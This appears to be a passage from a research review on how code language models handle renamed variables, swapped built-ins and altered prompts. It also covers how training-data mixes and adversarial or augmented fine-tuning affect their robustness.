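Comparing which tasks people and models got wrong gives better evidence that they share some difficulties. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy and the students' was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four models trained to reason, and at most 0.10 for the other three. A correlation of 1 would mean that the tasks had the same order of difficulty for both. A model can correlate with the students without being good at the task, since Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation but answered no more than 6% of questions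 correctly on any version.

All seven models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their scores are averages over many prompts, including some that discouraged reasoning. The comparison suggests that people also have trouble with altered code, but it can't show whether the strongest current models have the same difficulties as people.

### When familiar usage overrides a stated meaning

In most renaming tests, the new name is merely unhelpful or misleading. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, instead changed what familiar names mean and stated the change in the prompt. Python lets a program reassign its built-in functions, so one line can make `len` print a value and `print` measure its length:

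```python
len, print = print, len

def show_size(items):
    "Show how many items there are"
    len(print(items))      # correct after the swap
```

Without the first line, the correct code would be `print(len(items))`. Miceli-Barone and colleagues built 1,000 such tasks from functions on GitHub, each with two randomly chosen built-ins swapped. They compared the probability a model assigned to the correct function body with the probability it assigned to the original body, which the swap had made wrong. The two bodies are identical except that the two names are exchanged.

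All the models in this test, including versions of GPT-3, Codex and CodeGen, preferred the wrong body in every task. In the GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family, larger models preferred it more strongly, an example of inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models grow. But the CodeGen results hardly changed with size, and the larger of two Codex models did better than the smaller one.

Chat models had to choose the correct program from a pair. Anthropic's Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the models systematically chose the familiar code despite the swap.

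These results are the clearest case of common usage overriding a stated meaning, and they are consistent with training data being the cause. GitHub contains a vast number of programs in which `len` measures length and very few in which it prints. The CodeGen models trained further on Python alone also did worse than the multilingual versions they started from, perhaps because they had seen even more code that uses names in the usual way. But in ReCode's tests, the version trained further on Python was usually more robust at the largest size, so extra training on one language doesn't always make a model more fragile.

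In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-4o mini was right 1.65% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 2.80%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised GPT-4.1 nano's score to 14.35% but barely helped GPT-4o mini.

DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering, was right 94.0% of the time on a tenth of the test set. Swapped built-ins were presumably just as rare in its original code data, so a model can overcome a strong habit from its training data without seeing many counterexamples. R1 may also have seen the benchmark, which had been public since 2023.

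### Whether rare names do more harm

No published study appears to relate how often a name occurs in a model's training data to how much the model's performance drops when that name replaces another. The claim that models fail on renamed code because the new names were rare is therefore largely untested.

Spiess and colleagues took their replacement names from 50 large Python projects, choosing common names more often than rare ones. Renaming still lowered the accuracy of all 14 models, though for most of them the drop was too small to rule out chance. As with ALERT's `queue`, a new name probably doesn't have to be rare to cause errors. Because they didn't repeat the test with rare names, their results can't show whether rare names cause errors more often. A simple way to find out would be to repeat it with the least common names from the same projects, since both sets of names would be equally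 unrelated to the program.

Rarity alone is also an unlikely cause. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) notes that most identifiers are individually uncommon, so a model that failed on every rare name would do badly on most real code.

Comparisons of random and misleading variable names suggest that a name's meaning often matters more than its rarity. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) includes a table of earlier work that lists a 2024 study in which both kinds of name harmed code search and the detection of duplicate code, with misleading names often doing more damage. Random names are usually rarer, so they would be expected to do more damage if rarity mattered more.

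Training data could still matter by teaching models to associate names with behaviour, as it might for the models that predict vulnerabilities. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) calls such associations a plausible contributor to its renaming results, but adds that the results don't directly identify a mechanism inside the model.

The swapped built-ins could help test this explanation, because the tasks include very common functions and less common ones. If frequent use creates the habit, models should prefer the wrong code more strongly when the swap involves a common function such as `len`. Researchers could measure this preference by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the two versions, even for models that got every task wrong. They would need to account for how clearly each name describes its function, because `len` is both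 common and an obvious abbreviation of "length".

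## Training experiments that change the mix of languages and tasks

Training experiments can show whether the training mix causes a difference between models, because researchers change only the mix. But even two models trained on the same mix differ slightly, because training starts from random parameters. Most of the experiments below seem to use one model per mix, so small differences are weak evidence that the mix matters.

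Researchers can't change only one thing about a training mix, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens includes 4 billion tokens of system software. To raise that to 20 billion, researchers can remove 16 billion tokens of other code, or keep everything and train on 116 billion. In the first case, training on less of the other code may hide some of the benefit of the added system software. In the second, the model gets more training overall. If only 4 billion tokens of system software exist, the model has to train on each of them five times.

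### A second language instead of a second pass

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared repeating data in one programming language with adding data in another. The baseline model trained twice on 64 billion tokens of one language. The mixed model trained once on the same 64 billion tokens, plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. They then measured both models' validation loss (the average loss on code kept out of training) in the first language only.

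The synergy gain is the amount by which the second language lowers that loss:

$$\Delta(i, j) = L(i + i) - L(i + j)$$

Here $L(i + i)$ is the loss on language $i$ after training on it twice, and $L(i + j)$ is the loss on language $i$ after training on both languages. Yang and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, but they report improvements as positive gains. For example, the loss on Rust was 0.3954 after two passes over the Rust code and 0.3788 after one pass over Rust and one over JavaScript. The gain is 0.0166, or 4.2% of the baseline loss. The geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 67% to 68%.

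The table shows the best and worst partner for each language, with gains as a percentage of the baseline loss.

| Language tested | Best partner | Gain | Worst partner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | C# | 20.6% | Python | 6.0% |
| JavaScript | Python | 5.5% | Go | 1.3% |
| Go | Python | 4.8% | JavaScript | 2.7% |
| Rust | JavaScript | 4.2% | Go | 2.8% |
| TypeScript | Python | 4.2% | Rust | 1.2% |
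| C# | Python | 3.8% | Go | 1.9% |
| Python | Java | 1.4% | Rust | −2.7% |

Six of the seven languages gained from every partner. Python gained only from Java, and the other five languages made it slightly worse.

Adding a second language cut the first language's share of the training data from 100% to 50%, yet the loss usually fell. So a language's share alone doesn't determine how well a model learns it. But the baseline model spent half its training on code it had already seen. The experiment therefore shows that adding a new language is usually more useful than repeating the same code, not whether 64 billion tokens of new code in the same language would have been better still.

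Yang and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that languages with similar syntax benefit most from joint training. In their main example, Java and C#, adding C# lowered the loss on Java by 20.6%, but adding Java lowered the loss on C# by only 1.9%. Python was the best partner for four languages, including C#, even though its syntax is quite different.

The Java gains also look suspiciously large. Java's baseline loss of 0.903 is the highest of the seven languages, although Yang and colleagues' single-language experiments suggest that Java is about as predictable as Rust, whose baseline loss is 0.395. If Java's baseline run went badly, all six of its gains are too high. No gain for any other language exceeds 5.5%.

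Yang and colleagues write that a second language can significantly help most languages with little available code, but they tested only common languages with at least 64 billion tokens each. They list SQL and assembly among the languages still to explore. If a language had only 1 billion tokens, the baseline model would have to train on the same code 128 times, so a second language might help much more than it did in their experiment.

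Yang and colleagues also write that language diversity "improves model robustness", but they measured how well models predict ordinary code and didn't test whether renaming or rewording changes the models' answers. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) repeats the claim when explaining how its developers divided their code data among languages.

### Equal and unequal shares

Yang and colleagues also tested directly whether a balanced mix is better. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of code and 50 billion tokens of English text. One model received 50 billion tokens of each programming language. The other received more Python and less of the languages that models learn quickly, such as Rust.

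The model trained on unequal shares of the languages did better on average at writing programs and at translating between languages, and Yang and colleagues report that no language got much worse. This is evidence that imbalance is not always harmful. However, the experiment compared only one pair of models, and every language still had plenty of data, so it provides little evidence about domains or languages that are nearly absent from a corpus.

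The arrangement of the data can also matter. Yang and colleagues trained some models on programs placed next to their translations, and others on the programs in random order. For models with 7 billion parameters, the pairing raised the share of Java problems solved from 14.6% to 32.3% but lowered the share of Python problems from 34.2% to 26.2%. The average over five languages barely changed (32.5% to 33.8%). Pairing also improved translation between languages that were never paired in the training data, such as Java and Go, because both were paired with Python.

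### Code and ordinary text

The largest effects come from removing code altogether. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the number of training tokens, $D$. The part of the loss that more data can remove is proportional to $D^{-\beta}$. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) reports that taking code out of a general training mix lowered $\beta$ for HumanEval from 0.45 to 0.18. This means that doubling the data removes only 12% of that part of the loss, instead of 27%.

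This confirms that a model needs some code to learn code efficiently, but a code model's corpus already has plenty. Whether ordinary text can make up for a shortage of code is a more relevant question. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in a different paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, compared training on pure code with training on two mixes that were 30% and 70% natural language. The 30% mix helped small models when code was scarce, but pure code was better for larger models or when there was more code.

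Luo and colleagues compared models that had seen the same amount of code, so a model trained on the 30% mix had about 43% more training data in total. It still did worse at larger scales, which makes the evidence of harm more convincing. The benefit is less certain because it is clearest in a fitted curve for a model with 31.6 million parameters, which is smaller than any model they describe training. The smallest of those have about 200 million.

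### Replacing coding instructions with general ones

Two papers from 2024 varied the tasks in the data instead of the languages. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) started with an artificial task that allowed full control over how varied the data was. A small model receives a rule and a string of letters, and must apply the rule to the first match. For example, the rule `aa → bac` turns `caaba` into `cbacba`.

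Every model trained on one million examples, but the number of different rules varied. The models then had to apply rules they had never seen:

- With fewer than 300 rules, the models failed, however many examples of each rule they had seen.
- With 1,000 or more rules, they succeeded, even with only a handful of examples per rule.
- The change from failure to success came abruptly, at around 400 rules.

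Zhang and colleagues also made some rules much more common than others. With at least 10,000 rules, this imbalance did little harm. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the imbalance was large enough, they think because the model was then effectively learning from fewer than 500 rules. In this task, imbalance is harmful only if it leaves too few rules that the model sees often enough.

The kind of variety mattered too. Models trained only on rules with a strict pattern, such as letters repeated several times (`aaabbb → bbbccc`), couldn't apply rules with a looser pattern. Mixing in a second strict pattern didn't help, but mixing three did. So adding more examples of the same kind may not help a model with a new kind. But each rule here is a pair of short strings, and there is no reason to expect the threshold of 400 to apply to programming.

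Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned two code models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and CodeQwen-7B, on 20,000 instructions. They replaced some of the coding instructions with general ones from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows average pass@1 on HumanEval, MBPP and versions of both with more tests.

| Coding instructions | General instructions | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeQwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
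| 19,000 | 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| 17,000 | 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Replacing 10% of the coding instructions with general ones worked best for both models, and the advantage mostly shrank as the share of general instructions grew. In the row with 4,000 general instructions, the two models have identical scores on all four benchmarks, so one set is probably a copying error.

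The gains are small enough that chance could explain much of them. The model trained on DeepSeek-Coder's best mix solved ten more of HumanEval's 164 problems than the baseline and did slightly worse on MBPP. Every mix beat the baseline, but they were all compared with the same baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, every mix would look better than it is.

*ONLY-IF* (2024), the same three researchers' second paper, reports the same string-rewriting results and almost exactly the same code scores as the first, so it isn't an independent confirmation. It also claims that training on 20,000 mixed instructions gave a higher score than training on 75,000 coding instructions (67.1 against 66.4), but the two runs used different training methods. The larger run adjusted all of the model's parameters, while the smaller one used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

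*ONLY-IF* does add two experiments. In one, a model applies algebra rules such as $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$ to longer expressions, and again more varied rules improved its results on new ones. In the other, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a general model on mathematics, coding and logic problems, with or without more varied instructions. This table helps explain where the gains come from:

| Training data | Average on all tests | Average without the instruction-following test |
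|---|---|---|
| 20,000 problems | 39.1 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 problems and 10,000 varied instructions | 44.9 | 49.0 |
| 80,000 problems | 41.7 | 51.6 |

Across all tests combined, training on the varied mix worked better than training on four times as many problems of the original kind. The larger set did better when the test of how precisely a model follows instructions was left out. Varied instructions may therefore mainly teach a model to do exactly what the prompt asks, which would also help it on coding benchmarks but wouldn't fill gaps in its knowledge of programming.

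### Three kinds of exercise from one project

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) kept the software project fixed and varied the task. They built three tasks from Django, the Python web framework. In generation, the model writes a method from its description. In completion, it receives the first half of a method and writes the rest. In repair, it receives a file with one damaged method and an error report, and must find and fix the method.

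Two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder were fine-tuned on each task separately, using 3,180 examples, and tested on 359 others. Related classes always went into the same set, so the models weren't tested on methods closely related to those they had trained on. The models also attempted 341 LiveCodeBench problems, which don't involve Django. The table gives pass@1, with each model's score on its own training task in bold.

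| Model | Fine-tuned on | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | nothing further | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| 32B | generation | **71.0** | 54.6 | 42.9 | 22.9 |
| 32B | completion | 66.0 | **74.7** | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| 32B | repair | 69.1 | 56.8 | **56.3** | 25.5 |
| 7B | nothing further | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 |
| 7B | generation | **58.2** | 50.1 | 15.9 | 16.4 |
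| 7B | completion | 19.8 | **64.1** | 1.4 | 15.0 |
| 7B | repair | 55.7 | 51.3 | **41.0** | 15.0 |

All six fine-tuned models improved on their own task, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tasks, 5 scores rose and 13 fell. Many of these changes are too small to interpret, since a score near 60% on 359 test items has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The three largest drops were all in models trained on completion. Shibaev and colleagues say the smaller model scored low because it had learned the output format too rigidly. A model trained to write only the second half of a method may keep doing so when the task is to write a whole one.

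A similar pattern appeared in seven public models that other teams had fine-tuned on recordings of agents fixing bugs. These models had gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, where 46% of the tasks come from Django. On the three Django tasks and LiveCodeBench, 10 of their 28 scores rose and 18 fell.

Generation may be an exception to the lack of transfer. Six of the seven public models improved on it, as did three of the four models fine-tuned on another Django task. The gains were at most 5 points, and most of them depend on a single baseline score for the 32B model, so the evidence is modest.

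The study shows that more training on a project's code doesn't necessarily improve a model's performance on every task in that project. A model's poor performance in a domain may therefore not be due only to a lack of data from that domain, since the kind of training matters too. But Django is a popular public project whose code probably appeared many times in the original models' pre-training data, so a few thousand more examples may have added little. The result could be quite different for a domain that is almost absent from pre-training.

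### Keeping unusual programs out of training

In *CodeS*, Hu, Guo and colleagues tested models on kinds of programs they had kept out of the training data. Each model had to identify which of 75, 250 or 800 exercises a program solves. The held-out programs came from other programmers, came from a later date, or had unusual tokens or syntax trees. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on these programs compared with test programs similar to the training data.

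| Dataset | How the programs differ | CNN | RoBERTa | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 75 exercises | Programmer | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Python, 75 exercises | Date | −4.9 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Python, 75 exercises | Tokens | −36.5 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| Python, 75 exercises | Syntax tree | −25.8 | −12.8 | −12.5 |
| Java, 250 exercises | Programmer | −3.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Java, 250 exercises | Tokens | −23.2 | −9.1 | −7.7 |
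| Java, 250 exercises | Syntax tree | −10.8 | −9.3 | −8.8 |
| Python, 800 exercises | Programmer | −10.3 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Python, 800 exercises | Tokens | −25.4 | −8.5 | −7.5 |
| Python, 800 exercises | Syntax tree | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

The CNN, a simple network without pre-training, lost 23 to 37 points on programs with unusual tokens, while CodeBERT lost less than 8. Hu and colleagues suggest that CodeBERT lost less because it was pre-trained on several programming languages. Pre-training in general, or the larger network, is a more likely explanation, because RoBERTa, originally a model of English text, did almost as well as CodeBERT.

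*CodeS* gives weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that trains on two different mixes, because a program with an unusual syntax tree may be harder to classify even for a model trained on many like it. Researchers could test this by training a second model with some of the unusual programs included and comparing both models on the rest. When Hu and colleagues split the programs at random as a check, accuracy changed by about one point at most, which shows that splitting the data doesn't by itself cause the drops.

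### The missing experiment on domains

These experiments vary quite different kinds of diversity:

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Programming languages | Total training tokens | Loss, and programs that pass tests |
| Luo and colleagues | Share of ordinary text | Amount of code | Loss on industrial code |
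| Zhang and colleagues | Share of general instructions | Number of instructions | Programs that pass tests |
| Shibaev and colleagues | Kind of exercise | Software project | Programs that pass tests |
| Hu and colleagues | Programmers, dates, tokens or syntax | Set of exercises | Correct labels |

None of these experiments changes the balance between domains such as web code and system software, and ones that do are hard to find. Hu and colleagues left differences between software domains to future work.

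*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) describes an experiment that kept 70% of the pre-training data fixed and varied the other 30%. Performance on 14 of 27 tasks changed detectably with how much of that task the data contained, which supports the idea that exposure matters for some tasks. The experiment detected no effect for the other 13. The paper also tested a method that adjusts the mix automatically according to the loss. The method cut the most relevant source to below 5% of the mix and did worse than all three fixed mixes it was compared with.

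*How code helps different tasks?* (2026) sorts code by what it does, such as counting items or processing them in order, and fine-tunes models on selected categories. These categories are closer to functionalities than to domains. The paper calls its comparisons exploratory because it chose some categories using results on the same tests it used for the comparisons.

Training on more languages doesn't guarantee that a model sees code from more domains. For their single-language experiments, Yang and colleagues used a corpus that matches Python programs with equivalents in other languages. If they also used it for the mixing experiment, the second language mostly repeated the same tasks in different syntax. If they used ordinary GitHub code instead, adding JavaScript also added web code, and the gain could have come from the new language or the new domain. Varying the tasks doesn't guarantee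 more domains either, since all three of Shibaev and colleagues' tasks come from one web framework.

Yang and colleagues' design would work well for comparing domains if the language stayed fixed. One model could train twice on system software written in C, while another trained on it once and then on C code from other domains. A third model, trained on the same software once and then on new system software in C, would show whether more code from the same domain helps more than variety. Researchers could find the code with a classifier like Zanartu and colleagues'. They could then test each model on tasks from several domains, with original and renamed variables, to measure the effects of domain and variable names in the same experiment.

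## Training experiments that add altered code

Researchers can also add variety to training data without collecting more code by altering existing programs or task descriptions, for example by renaming variables or adding typos. Training on the altered versions generally makes models more robust to the same kinds of change. There is much less evidence that it helps with other changes or with unfamiliar code.

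### Three ways to use altered code

The simplest method, data augmentation, adds altered copies of training examples that keep the correct label. Suppose the function `buffer_empty` has the label "sound" in the training data. Augmentation can add a copy with the variable `buffer` renamed to `queue` and the same label. With enough such copies, the variable name no longer helps to predict the label, so the model gains little by relying on it.

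Random alterations waste some effort, because the model may already handle most of them. Adversarial training instead searches for the altered version on which the model currently does worst, and trains on that one. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, use a min-max objective of this kind:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} L(\theta;\, T(x),\, y) \right]$$

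Here $x$ is a program, $y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of allowed alterations. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging alteration, and the outer minimum adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that loss. If three altered versions of a function have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5, augmentation trains on one at random, with an expected loss of 0.7, while adversarial training uses the version with a loss of 1.5.

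Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method allows sequences of changes to the code, and a change can leave details open, such as a variable's new name. With 1,000 possible names for each of five variables, a function has about $10^{15}$ renamed versions. A training program can therefore only search for a version that the model handles badly, with no guarantee that it is close to the worst. The search also has to use little compute, because the model's weaknesses change as it learns and the search must be repeated. In Du and colleagues' tests, ALERT ran the model 1,946 times per program on average. At that rate, one pass through the 22,000 functions in the vulnerability data would take about 43 million runs.

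In the published version of the same paper, Henkel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) report that adversarial training beat augmentation in every evaluation they ran.

Contrastive learning doesn't need labels. It trains a model to give a program and its altered copy similar representations, while keeping the representations of different programs apart. A common form of the loss is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j^-/\tau}}$$

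where $s^+$ is the cosine similarity between a program and its altered copy, each $s_j^-$ is its similarity to a different program, and $\tau$ is a constant. Let $\tau$ be 0.1 and suppose there is one other program, with a similarity of 0.5. If the renamed copy has a similarity of 0.6, the loss is 0.31. If training raises that to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.02.

### How to avoid teaching a model to write typos

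All three methods work well for classifiers because a function's label stays the same after renaming. A model that writes code is harder to train this way because the correct output changes with the input. If a loop variable in the prompt is renamed from `i` to `b`, the rest of the function has to use `b` too.

There is also a risk that the model learns to produce the alterations. If the training text includes typos and code that never runs, next-token prediction raises the probability of writing them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, addressed this problem by leaving the unnatural tokens out of the loss:

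$$L = -\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[m_i \neq F] \, \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The label $m_i = F$ marks a token that the alteration inserted or changed without affecting what should come next. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[m_i \neq F]$ is 0 for those tokens and 1 for all others. In this example, the middle line is dead code:

```python
total = 0
while False: total = 1       # left out of the loss
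for price in prices:
    total += price
```

The model still reads the middle line when it predicts the loop below, so it is trained to continue correctly after dead code but not to write it. Renamed variables stay in the loss because the model has to learn to use the new name consistently.

CodeFort also penalises the model when its predictions for the unaltered parts of a program differ between the original and the altered copy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k P_k \ln (P_k / Q_k)$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of next-token probabilities. It is zero if the predictions match. If the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the original but 0.6 and 0.4 in the copy, the penalty is 0.23.

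Zhang and colleagues applied these methods to CodeGen models and tested them with ReCode, the benchmark of altered prompts. The average robust pass rate rose from 14.79% to 21.74%. For changes to syntax, the relative drop in the pass rate shrank from 95.02% to 54.95%. This means that with the altered syntax, the models still solved about 45 of every 100 problems they could solve with the original prompt, compared with about 5 before this training.

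That is a large improvement, but CodeFort also took its training alterations from ReCode. In ReCode's results, dead code accounted for the whole syntax drop of CodeGen-16B-mono. A model that had only learned to ignore the kind of dead code ReCode inserts would therefore show much of the gain. The CodeGen models date from 2022, so the pass rates themselves are mostly of historical interest.

The contrastive objective that had helped other kinds of code model made almost no difference here. The objective compares programs using a single representation of each, which Zhang and colleagues suspect is too coarse for a model that has to predict every token.

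### Fine-tuning on altered task descriptions

A more recent experiment includes a comparison that is easy to overlook: what happens if a model gets the same extra training without any alterations? Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, one of them at two levels of numerical precision. The fine-tuning data had 30,087 programming instructions with answers. They altered only the English descriptions, in nine ways:

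- Character changes were typos, swapped letters and changed capitalization.
- Word changes were added synonyms, substituted synonyms and different word endings.
- Sentence changes were back-translation, the past tense and the future tense.

The table shows pass@1 on 161 HumanEval problems, averaged over the six setups. The altered data and the altered prompts both mix all nine kinds of change. The last column shows the average of the six relative drops.

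| Fine-tuning data | Original prompts | Altered prompts | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Unaltered instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Altered instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Fine-tuning on unaltered instructions accounted for more than 90% of the total reduction in the relative drop, so most of the robustness gain in this experiment came from ordinary extra training.

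The models may have been failing for a reason that any fine-tuning would fix. Before fine-tuning, changes to whole sentences cut StarCoderBase-1B's pass rate from 15.3% to 3.4%, whereas in ReCode, putting the descriptions in the past tense left CodeGen-16B-mono's pass rate unchanged. These are different models, but the gap is large enough that something besides the wording, such as the layout of the altered prompts, may have caused the failures before fine-tuning.

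The further benefit of altered instructions is smaller than it appears from the last column. On average, they raised the score on altered prompts by half a point and lowered the score on original prompts by one point. Both changes reduce the relative drop, but only the rise means that the models solve more problems. Calculated from the average scores, the relative drop falls from about 15% to about 10%. If the score on original prompts had stayed at 30.9%, the relative drop would have fallen only to about 13%, so more than half of the apparent improvement comes from lower scores on original prompts. The clearest case is StarCoderBase-3B, whose relative drop shrank from 6.7% to 2.1% although its score on altered prompts rose by just 0.2 points.

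CodeLlama-7B did benefit, with its score on altered prompts rising from 25.4% to 29.3%. The lower-precision version improved by a smaller amount. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model in the study, scored lower on altered prompts after training on altered instructions (42.4%) than after training on unaltered ones (45.2%).

Liu and colleagues also varied the share of altered instructions from 0% to 100% and recommend 50% to 70%. The score on original prompts fell by less than 5 points at every share, while the relative drop shrank by up to 20 points, with the largest reduction for CodeLlama-7B at 70%. But robustness didn't rise steadily with the share, and it varied with which altered instructions the random sample included. The best share also depended on the model, so 50% to 70% is a rough guide at most.

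With the share fixed at 60%, doubling the dataset made four of the six setups more robust, and tripling it mostly gave no further benefit. The gains may not have come from a greater variety of alterations, because a larger dataset also means more training, and plain training had already helped a lot.

### Passing the test that a model trained for

Yang and colleagues, who developed ALERT, further fine-tuned the two models they had attacked, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on adversarial examples generated by ALERT. Accuracy against its examples then increased by 87.59% for CodeBERT and 92.32% for GraphCodeBERT.

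These gains may overstate how much of the problem is solved, because a model scores zero on the adversarial examples generated against it, and a second model can score higher just by making different mistakes. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on ordinary data would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

Running the search again on the hardened model is a harder test. Suppose, as before, that each of 100 names has an independent 1% chance of changing the answer, so that a search succeeds about 63% of the time. If training makes 30 of those names harmless, the model will pass every test that uses only those 30. But a new search over the other 70 still succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^{70}$, or about 51%. The training might have no effect on attacks that reorder statements or insert dead code.

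The table shows the HumanEval pass rates, in percent, that Liu and colleagues report for StarCoderBase-1B. They give some idea of how well training on one kind of change carries over to another.

| Fine-tuning data | Original prompts | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character changes | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
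| Word changes | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Sentence changes | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All nine kinds | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Training on character changes helped the model slightly with those changes, but it solved fewer problems with altered words or sentences than the model trained on unaltered data. Training on word changes didn't help with word changes. It reduced the relative drop on them from 13.6% to 3.5%, but only because the model had become worse at the original prompts. Training on the mixed data gave the best results on character changes and roughly matched or beat training on unaltered data for word and sentence changes.

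Most of these differences are too small to rely on, since a score of about 17% on 161 problems has a standard error of about 3 points. They still show why a test should include kinds of change absent from training and report the number of problems solved as well as the drop.

### Unfamiliar sources and other languages

Henkel and colleagues tested whether training on altered code also helps models with unfamiliar real code, which would link the two senses of robustness. Their adversarially trained models did better on unseen data from different sources, but not clearly better on code in a programming language they hadn't trained on.

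One possible explanation is that code from a new source differs from the training data partly in its names and coding habits, as an altered copy differs from its original. A model that has learned to rely less on names should handle both better. But renaming variables in Java doesn't prepare a model for the different keywords and syntax of a new language.

However, the models may have improved in general. In the 2020 version of the paper, adversarial training raised the F1 score on unaltered code in seven of eight comparisons. A model that improves on familiar code will often improve on code from elsewhere, even if it is just as sensitive to the difference between them. To separate these explanations, researchers could take a normally trained model and an adversarially trained model that score the same on code from the original source, and check which model's score drops less on code from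 the new source.

Two collections of code can also come from different projects and still cover much the same programming domains. In domains that are nearly absent from the training data, altered copies are unlikely to help much because they contain no new facts. A model can't learn from a thousand renamed versions of a web program how to find the square root of a 600-digit number in an RSA attack, or which function Neovim uses to watch a file. At best, alterations can help a model apply what it already knows when the names or wording are unfamiliar.

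### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off, with pass@1 usually 1 to 3 points lower than after plain fine-tuning. The gains in F1 that Ramakrishnan and colleagues found suggest otherwise. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, also report improving both robustness and accuracy by applying adversarial training to the embeddings of code.

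Part of the apparent conflict between these results comes from how the experiments used altered data. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, altered instructions replaced the originals, so fine-tuning included no clean descriptions. CodeFort's best method keeps every original program in a batch and adds altered copies of some of them. That should protect accuracy on ordinary code, but it requires more computation per batch.

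The kind of alteration probably matters too. Consistent renaming keeps the label correct, but rewording a description can change the task, as it may have done in some of ReCode's prompts. Training on examples whose labels no longer match the task teaches the model to give wrong answers.

In Liu and colleagues' study, models trained on altered instructions scored 3.8 points higher on original prompts than models with no fine-tuning, but one point lower than models with plain fine-tuning. The second comparison is more relevant for a developer who plans to fine-tune anyway.

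### What has been tried on larger models

Liu and colleagues experimented on models with up to 7 billion parameters and warn that results may differ above 8 billion. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are far smaller. Comparable experiments on the largest current models are hard to find, and developers rarely disclose whether their training data includes deliberately altered code.

The small average drops of coding agents on rewritten repositories don't show whether training on altered code helps stronger models. Those agents may be stable because their models trained on altered code, because they trained on far more ordinary code, or because they can run tests and fix their mistakes. DeepSeek-Coder's result is a reason not to assume that altered data would help stronger models. It had the smallest relative drop before fine-tuning, at 59%, and it was the only one of the six setups whose relative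 drop was clearly larger after fine-tuning on altered instructions than on unaltered ones. But it has only 1.3 billion parameters, and a single small model is weak evidence about models hundreds of times its size.
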